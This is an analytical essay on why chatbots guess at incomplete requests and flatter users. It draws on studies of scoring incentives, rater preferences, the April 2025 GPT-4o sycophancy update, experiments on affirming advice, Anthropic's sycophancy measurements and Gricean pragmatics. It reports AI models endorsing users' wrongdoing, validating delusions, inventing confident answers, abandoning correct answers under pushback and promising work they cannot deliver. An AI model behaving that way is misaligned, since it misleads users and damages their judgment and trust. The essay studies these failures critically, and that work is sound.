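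Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover misunderstandings of what the user meant. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about cellphones. They define errors by the prompt and the answer alone, so their definition doesn't count this as an error.

Human raters can also undervalue questions, even if they don't prefer flattery. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that raters who judge single replies may find an attempted answer more helpful than a question, even if the answer is wrong or long-winded. Ordinary preference training optimizes for the reply that is most useful on its own, whereas the user benefits from the whole conversation. Because the raters are not the user, they also often have to guess what the user wanted.

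Herlihy and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, used GPT-4 and simulated users to test how much asking a question helps a chatbot recommend films. They did not test this view on raters. Each user had up to four preferences and revealed only some of them in the request. Another model played the user and disclosed a further preference only if the chatbot asked. The score was the share of the four possible preferences that the recommended films satisfied.

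A question scored nothing on the first turn because it recommended no films. By the second turn, conversations that opened with a question did much better, especially when the request revealed at most one preference. Questions were also shorter on average than direct answers or lists of options for different cases. A rater who saw only the opening reply would have missed most of this benefit.

GPT-4 could ask good enough questions when told to, but by default it mostly answered. Telling it to consider whether it had enough information hardly changed its behaviour. Telling it to ask about important missing factors did change its behaviour, but it then often asked more than three questions at once when the request was very vague. This is more consistent with a trained habit of answering than with an inability to ask. However, the simulated users answered every question willingly and truthfully,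 and real users may not.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) later found that an early guess can also damage the rest of the conversation. They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

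The loss came mainly from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model and compared each model's good and bad runs. Scores near the top of the range fell by 15%, while the gap between good and bad runs grew by 112%. The models made assumptions early, attempted full solutions too soon, and then relied on those attempts even after the user supplied the missing details.

The scoring counted only the model's best attempt in each conversation, so a wrong early answer did not directly lower the score. Its effect on later answers is therefore a plausible reason for much of the loss. A rater who sees only a single reply cannot see that effect. The models tested, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recover better.

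*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) contains some direct evidence, produced by accident, of how people mark questions. The study's rules told two raters to count a reply that only asked for clarification as an abstention. Both raters instead marked many such replies as wrong answers, including all 19 among the replies that both had scored. Because the two agreed closely with each other, the usual check on raters' consistency did not reveal the mistake. The researchers later corrected 247 labels, some of them for refusals. These raters were comparing answers with a key, which is a different job from choosing the better of two replies.

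### Guesses with nobody to flatter

Sadi and colleagues gave five open models 142 factual questions on which the user had no opinion to flatter. Each question came in two forms, one complete and one with the main subject removed. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the subject was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Among the questions they did answer, their error rate rose from 39.1% for the complete form to 52.0% for the incomplete one.

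Users had little warning that these answers were guesses. The model named the subject it had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions. Wrong answers contained a hedge 27.3% of the time when the question was incomplete and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The models guessed even though no answer was more welcome than another, and Sadi and colleagues note that this fits the scoring explanation. But the researchers did not test causes, and their instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged questions. A model that followed accuracy scoring perfectly would never have asked a question, so other parts of the models' training must have favoured asking in some cases.

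Scoring also explains why chatbots guess better than it explains why they leave out the hedge. A grader who looks only for the right name gives "I think it was the Apache" the same mark as "The Apache". The missing hedge is explained by the preference for direct answers that Fein and colleagues found in reward models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two pressures, arguing that benchmarks penalise abstention and that reward models pick up annotators' liking for confident, fluent answers. Raters' taste in style may therefore influence answers even where nobody is being flattered.

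Accuracy scoring does much less to explain warmth or praise. A test that checks an answer against a key gives the same score whether or not the answer opens with a compliment. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about the opener "Certainly". They say a single dedicated test could fix it because the opener hardly affects other scores. Their explanation covers the unfounded assumption in the reply about the report, but not the comforting "Absolutely". It also doesn't cover the promise to have the report ready, because a promise of later work gets no points on a test that scores only the immediate answer.

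Accuracy scoring should also discourage the false admissions of error that Sharma and colleagues observed, because a model that would otherwise answer correctly loses a point by adopting a user's mistake. When the model is uncertain, the user's suggestion may be useful evidence, and adopting it could be the best guess. Scoring can therefore explain some agreement under uncertainty, but not why a model would abandon a well-supported answer.

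The scoring explanation also predicts that training on automatically checked answers makes models more willing to guess. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, offers only indirect evidence, because it measures false claims in answers instead of how often models abstain. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, reasoning before answering reduced false claims, but more reasoning didn't necessarily reduce them further. Models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims that could be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model. Some errors that look like a greater willingness to guess may therefore come from making more claims.

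### Tests that deduct points

Some benchmarks already penalize errors. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, and deducts points for wrong answers. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy measured up to then, at 57%. When it lacked the answer, it made one up 86% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

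Those two numbers imply that GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%. If each error lost a point, it would score 20 out of 100. A hypothetical model that knew only half the answers, but made up an answer to 36% of the remaining questions, would score 32. Which model looks better therefore depends on the scoring rule.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that an unreleased Google model had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on a newer version of the test, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. This later result counts against Money.it's conclusion that leading models are only becoming more confident when they are wrong. Because the test version changed, a direct comparison with GPT-5.5 is unreliable, but a model can evidently answer many questions correctly and still rarely invent answers. It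 is unknown whether penalties in tests caused the low rate, since Google could have reduced guessing for other reasons.

Deducting points also changes what companies can claim for their products. In the French commentary *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, Storchan (2026) reads OpenAI's argument as both a commercial and a technical repositioning. If some errors will remain however much text a model learns from, a company can present its chatbot as a work assistant with search and other tools instead of a replacement for an encyclopedia. Storchan argues that rewarding models for expressing uncertainty would mean revising the promises on which the industry grew.

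## The view that companies profit from answers users like

After raters and tests have shaped a model during training, the company decides which version to release, and it can see how users respond to each candidate. If users rate comforting answers higher and come back more often for them, a company that earns money from use has good reason to release the more comforting version. It would have this reason even if raters had no bias and no test rewarded guessing.

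Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and user retention targets reward continued conversation, even when the user would be better off with less of it. A company learns immediately whether a user liked an answer but rarely learns whether the advice worked, because that would take a follow-up days or weeks later. Training needs many scores, so it comes to depend on quick, plentiful signals.

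In the invented exchange about the report, the user may click thumbs-up as soon as the promise appears. If the user clicks thumbs-down on Friday, that rating probably applies to the chatbot's reply that day, so the promise still has a good rating.

In Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), an outside commentator named Ahmed says that tuning a model to be helpful can accidentally lead to people-pleasing. He adds that developers who want to keep users engaged may be giving up the truthfulness that makes the product useful.

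### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

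OpenAI published two accounts that week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and describes the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". It mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks only as one of the signals OpenAI normally uses to teach its models.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that this update added a reward based on those clicks, along with memory changes and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' clicks probably made this worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases the chatbot's memory of a user also contributed, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

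Adding a new training signal can lead a chatbot to favor flattery even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose the old signal scores a correcting answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while a new signal based on users' clicks scores the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. If clicks have a quarter of the total weight, the correcting answer still leads by 0.075. If they have half the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and further training amplifies that lead. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

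The tests before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI they were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the users' approval and launched the update because of that approval, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

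So users' approval did decide a release that the company's own experts had doubts about. OpenAI's accounts don't cover money or growth, but a New York Times investigation does. In the version published as Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees say users preferred a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success for ChatGPT.

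According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If that is correct, OpenAI overruled a specific warning. But OpenAI describes the warning as vague and the failure as mainly one of measurement.

The problem also seems to have started before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another printing of the investigation, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Restoring the previous version removed the most obvious flattery, but probably not all of the behaviour behind those emails.

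### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' advice with people's and then measured how the chatbots' advice affected users. They tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

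The models answered three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

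Cheng and colleagues measured how often an answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They counted only answers that took an explicit position, leaving out neutral answers and those that merely implied approval. For the Reddit posts, the models had to just say whether the user was at fault.

People endorsed the user's action in 39% of the advice requests, and the paper reports a rate 48% higher for the models. This probably means 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%, because the charts label it as a difference from the human figure. The models sided with the user on 51% of the Reddit posts. The human figure was 0% because the researchers had chosen only posts that the community condemned. For the harmful statements, the models endorsed the action in 47% of cases.

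News reports often say that chatbots affirm users 49% more than humans do. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives that figure for the advice requests and Reddit posts combined, so the figure appears to be an average of the two differences.

The 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, describes a Reddit user who left bags of rubbish on a branch in a park without bins. The human verdict was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up commendable. According to the preprint, this version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, five months before the flattering update.

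### What affirmation does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts and read an answer that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. The first experiment also compared a warm, human-like style with a neutral, machine-like one. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had.

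In the third experiment, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

The table gives the estimated effect of an endorsing answer compared with a condemning one, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, two styles (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI label (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
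|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants whom the chatbot endorsed felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Yet they rated the answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. If users in general respond this way, a company that follows their ratings will favour a chatbot that makes them worse at resolving conflicts.

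Most of these outcomes are ratings that people gave immediately after a single session. The experiments with imagined conflicts included a measure closer to behaviour, in which participants wrote a message to the other person. After a condemning answer, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

The endorsing answers also contained less about the other person. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of the endorsing model's replies included a suggestion to consider the other person's view, while a much larger share of the condemning model's replies did. Cheng and colleagues propose this as one reason people became less willing to make amends, though they did not test it separately.

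Whether the answer endorsed people's behaviour affected how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the conflict, but a warm style had no significant effect on either. This supports treating a comforting tone and an unfounded claim separately, since a chatbot could apparently be kind to someone without making them more stubborn. People trusted an answer less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced both outcomes about as much.

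### Whether people notice

The experiments cannot show whether people can tell an affirming answer from a balanced one, because nobody received a balanced answer. The comparison chatbot had instructions to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often read neutral answers as approval.

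Stanford University's summary nevertheless says that participants described both kinds of chatbot as objective at the same rate, and suggests that they could not recognise excessive agreement. The preprint gives weaker evidence for this. When participants in the live chat wrote down their impressions, 7% of those with the endorsing chatbot and 8% of those with the condemning one described it as objective or unbiased. More than nine in ten did not mention objectivity. Someone could also notice that a chatbot had taken their side and still think that it had judged the case fairly.

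Flattery may be hard to spot because it is often indirect. In an example from a Stanford University study, a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The chatbot's reply called his actions unconventional and said they seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship, but never said that he was right. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, thinks users know that chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and more dogmatic about morality.

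Without a neutral condition, it is also hard to tell how much users want flattery. People may prefer an adviser who says they were right to one who says they behaved unacceptably, but still like a balanced adviser best. A company choosing its next model would rarely consider one that condemns everybody. OpenAI's A/B test was closer to a real commercial choice because every version tested was a candidate for release.

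### Anthropic's lower figures

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports much less sycophancy. The company took a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier found 37,657 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

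Another automatic classifier made these judgments, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifiers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so one Anthropic model was used to assess conversations with others. Staff checked a small number of the results by hand, using conversations that users had given them permission to read.

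The two studies sampled conversations differently, so they don't show that Claude is five times less sycophantic than the models Cheng and colleagues tested. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose many cases in which the user was in the wrong, so endorsing the user was usually a failure. Anthropic didn't select guidance conversations this way, and in many of them the user may have had a good plan.

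The two studies also calculated their percentages differently. The *Science* study counted only answers that took an explicit position, while Anthropic counted every guidance conversation. On the harmful statements, a typical model in the *Science* study took an explicit position in 1,432 of its 6,560 answers. If it endorsed the action in 47% of those, it did so in about 10% of all its answers. That is close to Anthropic's 9%, but the similarity means little, because some of the omitted answers approved of the action by implication, for instance by helping with it, and Anthropic's total included any conversations that gave Claude little opportunity to flatter. Cheng and colleagues found the same general pattern when they included implicit answers.

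Cheng and colleagues judged single answers from models available by August 2025, whereas Anthropic judged whole conversations from 2026. Anthropic also had no human comparison, so its 9% does not show whether Claude flatters people more or less than a friend would.

Comparisons within Anthropic's data are more informative. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, which made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Users also pushed back more often on this subject, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% on others. Across the data, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they did not. Anthropic suggests that staying neutral is harder under pushback because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic and has only one side of the story. This explanation does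 not depend on a wish to keep people talking.

### How much the money explains

An intention to return is weaker evidence than actual return. The four employees' statements about HH support the commercial explanation more directly, but they include no figures and concern a short test. Usage may also have fallen after OpenAI changed course. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a blog post by varunprajan, quotes Kashmir Hill of the New York Times, who wrote that making ChatGPT safer came with a trade-off of "less usage". Even if usage did fall, reduced flattery may not be the cause, because a safer chatbot may differ from the old one in many other ways.

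Evidence from real conversations supports the related claim that users' approval can be a poor guide to whether a chatbot helps them. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found rare cases in which the chatbot undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. Those users rated the conversations positively at first. Heavy use is not a reliable sign of benefit either. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that extended daily use correlated with worse outcomes, though this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more.

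Sycophancy does not seem to require developers to have a direct financial interest in each conversation. Stanford University reports that all 11 models affirmed users more often than people did, including the seven that anyone can download. When someone runs one of these seven on their own computer, its developer normally receives no fee or thumbs-up rating. Commercial pressure could still have influenced these models indirectly, because developers often train open models on answers from commercial ones.

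Companies have also acted against the behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its update within days and promised to block future releases with similar problems, even when A/B tests look good. Anthropic used its findings to write artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the ways users push back, and trained newer models on them. It then tested those models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because much else had changed between the models.

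A defender of the commercial explanation could reply that these companies were protecting their reputations, since a chatbot people distrust will eventually lose customers. This is plausible, but it weakens the explanation, because if profit can account for both flattery and its removal, then profit alone doesn't predict which one a company will choose. The explanation is more useful if it includes timing. Companies see approval within seconds and daily return within days, but the consequences of bad advice reach them later or never, so they can be expected to tolerate flattery until those consequences become visible. The GPT-4o episode fits this well. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should catch advice that users come to regret, but not advice that they remain happy with even though it harms someone else.

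The profit motive explains flattery better than it explains empty promises. A person who wrongly believes that they won an argument may never find out, and some of the harm falls on whoever deserved an apology. A user who expected a finished report on Friday notices when it doesn't arrive and knows what caused the failure. A company that wants repeat business should therefore want to prevent such promises, even if they earn a thumbs-up when they are made. If chatbots keep making them, a more likely reason is that the company hasn't measured them or that the model lacks information about its own setup.

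### Friction, comfort and what users need

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to correct the problem and call for audits before release. Cheng says in Stanford University's summary that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, but that this friction can be productive in healthy relationships.

Anderson and colleagues make a fuller case for advice that challenges people. They point out that a good therapist does not accept every story a client tells, and that people trust mentors partly because mentors will say unwelcome things. In their example, someone repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer the first time. Over several weeks, the same answer can keep the person from facing what is happening, and ratings of individual answers cannot detect this because no single reply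 was clearly wrong.

They propose that companies offer at least one mode designed for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose between a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them and a coach who challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain its objections, and users could overrule it.

Anderson and colleagues also discuss objections to a chatbot that pursues people's long-term good. It may seem intrusive or preachy, and users may stop using it. Somebody has to decide what counts as well-being, and people disagree about it. Measuring it would require follow-up questions about users' private lives, and the answers would be incomplete and biased. Making the mode optional partly addresses the concern about paternalism, but Anderson and colleagues accept that default settings and labels would still steer people. Users have already complained that ChatGPT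 was too flattering and, later, that it seemed cold.

The evidence that friction helps is also weaker than the argument for it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, condemnation made people more willing to apologise than endorsement did. The experiments do not show that the participants' relationships improved, or that an apology was always appropriate in the live chats. In those chats, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, and the chatbot condemned everyone in one group. Overly harsh advice could lead someone to apologise for a conflict that was not their fault.

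The experiments also do not show that comfort is worthless to people in distress, because the live chats concerned fairly minor conflicts, which the researchers chose partly to avoid upsetting anyone. Anderson and colleagues object to chatbots going from supporting a person to endorsing that person's account of events, not to emotional support itself. A chatbot can tell someone that a situation sounds painful without deciding who caused it, and the results for the warm style suggest that it can be kind without making people surer that they are right.

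The value of support also depends on what else is available. Some people in Anthropic's data told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. They could be left without any support if a chatbot withholds comfort, but a chatbot that endorses everything they say could leave a bad decision unchallenged. Anthropic had only the transcripts, so it could not tell how these people acted on the advice or what they would have done without it.

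## The view that filling gaps is ordinary and useful cooperation

People also fill gaps in each other's requests, without raters, test scores or revenue to encourage them. A colleague who hears "Can you sort out the report?" usually knows which report is due and who will read it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a short email to a landlord about a leak leaves out the tone, the exact length and the landlord's name. If the chatbot asked about each of these, the user could write the email faster alone. On this view, chatbots answer incomplete requests because good conversation partners do, and this habit mostly saves time, though it sometimes leads to bad answers.

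Leaving details out of a request is often sensible. Herlihy and colleagues point out that people may be unable to put all their preferences into words, or may reasonably leave some of the work to their conversational partner. They had a model classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It classified more than 23% as missing information without which a good answer would be difficult. For example, one user wrote that a friend barely talked to them any more and that they didn't know why. The defence of gap-filling is most convincing for a separate class of requests, which lacked only minor details and could still be answered well.

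### Grice and common ground

The philosopher Paul Grice described how listeners fill gaps in "Logic and Conversation", a lecture he gave in 1967 and published in 1975. His cooperative principle holds that people expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided this principle into four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (quantity). They should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (quality). They should be relevant (relation), and clear and brief (manner).

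In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say the garage is open, but the remark would be irrelevant if it were closed, so the driver assumes the passer-by thinks it is open. The listener fills the gap by asking what would make the remark sensible.

Another of Grice's examples limits the defence. Someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and hears, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer falls short on quantity because the traveller needs more detail. The traveller concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town and couldn't be more exact without breaking the maxim of quality. Naming a likely town would have sounded more helpful, but a cooperative speaker doesn't do it. Grice's theory therefore supports a chatbot that works out what a user probably meant, but not one that presents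 its guess as knowledge.

Listeners can infer so much because they share *common ground* with the speaker, meaning the things both take for granted and know the other takes for granted. In "Grounding in Communication" (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan explain how people keep this common ground up to date. A speaker presents something, and the listener gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, an "uh-huh" or a fitting reply. They continue until both believe the listener has understood well enough for their purpose. Both also try to keep their joint effort low, so a speaker may offer a rough phrase and let the listener repair it.

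The effort depends on the medium. Face to face, a frown can stop a speaker mid-sentence, and "The quarterly one?" takes two seconds to ask and answer. A chatbot cannot see the user frown, and it usually finishes its answer before the user can react. Between people, a fitting reply is good evidence that the listener understood, but a language model can give a false impression of understanding by writing a fitting reply to a request it has misread.

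The common ground may also be smaller than the user thinks. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI explains that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process, so the model sees only part of it. The user may not know this has happened or which part is missing. A user who described the report two hours earlier may reasonably write "the report", even though the model no longer has the description. A colleague who had forgotten the description would probably notice and ask.

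### What models get right without being told

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models meet unstated requirements. They studied the prompts that developers write for applications, using three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected possible requirements from published prompts, from a model's list of likely failures and from mistakes that small models had made. Three people then chose the ones they considered important, leaving 20 for each task.

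Each prompt in the main test stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A short program or another model then checked whether each answer met each requirement. These automatic judgments matched human ones 95.6% of the time.

The researchers counted a model as having guessed an unstated requirement if it met that requirement in at least 98% of its answers, which happened in 41.1% of cases. The other 58.9% can include requirements that models usually met, because meeting one nine times out of ten still counted as a miss. On average, leaving a requirement unstated lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6%, and in the worst case by 93.1%.

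Models correctly guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% of those that applied only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Yang, Shi and colleagues think training has probably built the common format preferences into the models. If so, in some cases where models seem to infer what a particular user wants, they are applying a default that suits most users.

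The researchers also deliberately chose requirements that many people would share. A default can satisfy a shared preference, but a chatbot could not learn from other people's reports which of two reports this user means. The 41.1% is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can write the landlord's email without asking about its format, but weak evidence that it can guess what "the report" refers to.

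The defaults also changed when developers updated the models. Yang, Shi and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, the success rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Most requirements, stated or not, had no drop that large, but GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim between its May and August 2024 versions. Success rates also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another for unstated requirements as for stated ones, though that variation includes improvements as well as declines.

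A developer can easily miss such failures. Suppose a requirement applies to one request in five and the model fails to meet it in half of those cases. One answer in ten will then show the failure, and a developer who reads n answers has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of seeing it. The developer would need to read 29 answers for a 95% chance, while a chatbot user normally sees only one answer.

Stating every requirement does not ensure that a model meets them all, which supports the case for letting models fill some gaps. Models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated only one, but GPT-4o met 85.0% when a prompt stated 19 together. Yang, Shi and colleagues used an automatic search to choose which requirements to leave out of prompts for Llama 3.3. This shortened the prompts by 41 to 45% and raised the success rate by 3.8% on average, so leaving out what a model does anyway can improve its answers.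 Yang, Shi and colleagues also consider missing details less serious in ordinary chat than in applications, because a chat user needs only one satisfactory answer and can try again. This assumes the user can tell that the first answer was unsatisfactory.

Results are worse when the missing information is specific to the user's situation. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, took 653 questions with pictures from Korean online forums. In one, a user photographed what was left of a ceiling hook and asked, "How do I remove this?" The researchers rewrote each question to state what the user had left to context, then scored answers to both versions against a checklist. With the rewritten questions, GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. Letting GPT-5 search the web with the original question helped less than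 rewriting the question did, presumably because a search is of limited use when it is unclear what to look for.

These figures probably exaggerate the everyday problem, because Choi and colleagues had removed the questions that strong models answered easily. The rewritten questions also described some of each picture, for example by naming the game in a screenshot, so part of the gain came from help with interpreting the picture. Still, people on the forum had answered every question, although some may have asked for details first.

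### When a question is worth asking

Whether to ask or answer depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong, what a wrong guess would cost and what the question would cost. If a question would settle the matter, it is worth asking when:

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

These figures are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose a wrong guess about the report wastes ten minutes, and reading and answering a question takes one minute. If the chance of a wrong guess is above 10%, the chatbot should ask. With two equally likely reports, the chance is 50%, so guessing wastes five minutes on average and asking takes one.

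Suppose a user asks for a dinner idea. Rejecting a suggestion and asking for another takes ten seconds, while answering a question about tastes takes twenty. The chatbot should therefore suggest something, even if the user is certain to reject it. But if the chatbot can also order the food, a wrong guess wastes money and an evening, so the same vague request justifies a question.

A question is less useful if its answer would still leave some doubt. If the answer would only reduce the chance of error from 20% to 15%, asking about the report would save half a minute on average but take a whole minute. These figures count only time. Questions may also irritate users, and Laban and colleagues suspect that a wrong guess distorts later answers.

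Herlihy and colleagues describe a similar trade-off with the question "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" A plain "Yes, it is!" takes no effort to read but is of little use. A long answer about every fabric and dress code covers more cases but is harder to read. A long list of questions would give the chatbot the most information, but few users would put up with it. A short question about the clothes and the dress code best balances usefulness and effort. Chatbots should often ask something before answering, but usually only a little.

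The rule so far assumes that the user notices a wrong guess immediately. If a chatbot polishes the wrong report and the user finds out on Friday, the mistake may waste three hours instead of ten minutes. If the user notices an unstated wrong guess immediately only half the time, a wrong guess wastes 95 minutes on average, and asking becomes worthwhile when the chance of error is just over 1%. A chatbot can avoid most of this lost time by opening with "I take it you mean the quarterly report". If the user always notices when that is wrong, a wrong guess wastes only ten minutes again, and the threshold returns to 10%. The table gives the average time lost in minutes, leaving out the second or two it takes to read the assumption.

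| Chance of a wrong guess | Guess without stating the assumption | Guess and state the assumption | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2% | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20% | 19 | 2 | 1 |

At a 2% chance of error, an unstated guess is the worst choice and a stated guess is the best. A chatbot can therefore answer most requests immediately and still cooperate well, as long as it states its assumptions. But the chance of error is hard to estimate. A model that fails to detect a gap in effect sets that chance at zero, so the rule never leads it to ask.

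### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept much of this defence in their published rules. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, discussed in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included a guideline headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, this means understanding what users, developers and OpenAI intend, instead of simply following instructions literally.

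Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the new version. A model helping a user compare job offers may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. This is the stated guess from the table, applied to a remembered preference. Stating the guess matters more as chatbots remember more, because a user may not expect a remark from last month to influence today's answer.

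Under the new version, as thezvi summarises it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should cover all the possibilities in an ambiguous question if it can, and seek clarification as needed. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. Covering every possibility can make an answer long, as in the outfit example. Thezvi's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For ambiguity, the difficult cases are those where the trouble of asking is close to the expected trouble of guessing, and "as needed" doesn't settle whether to ask.

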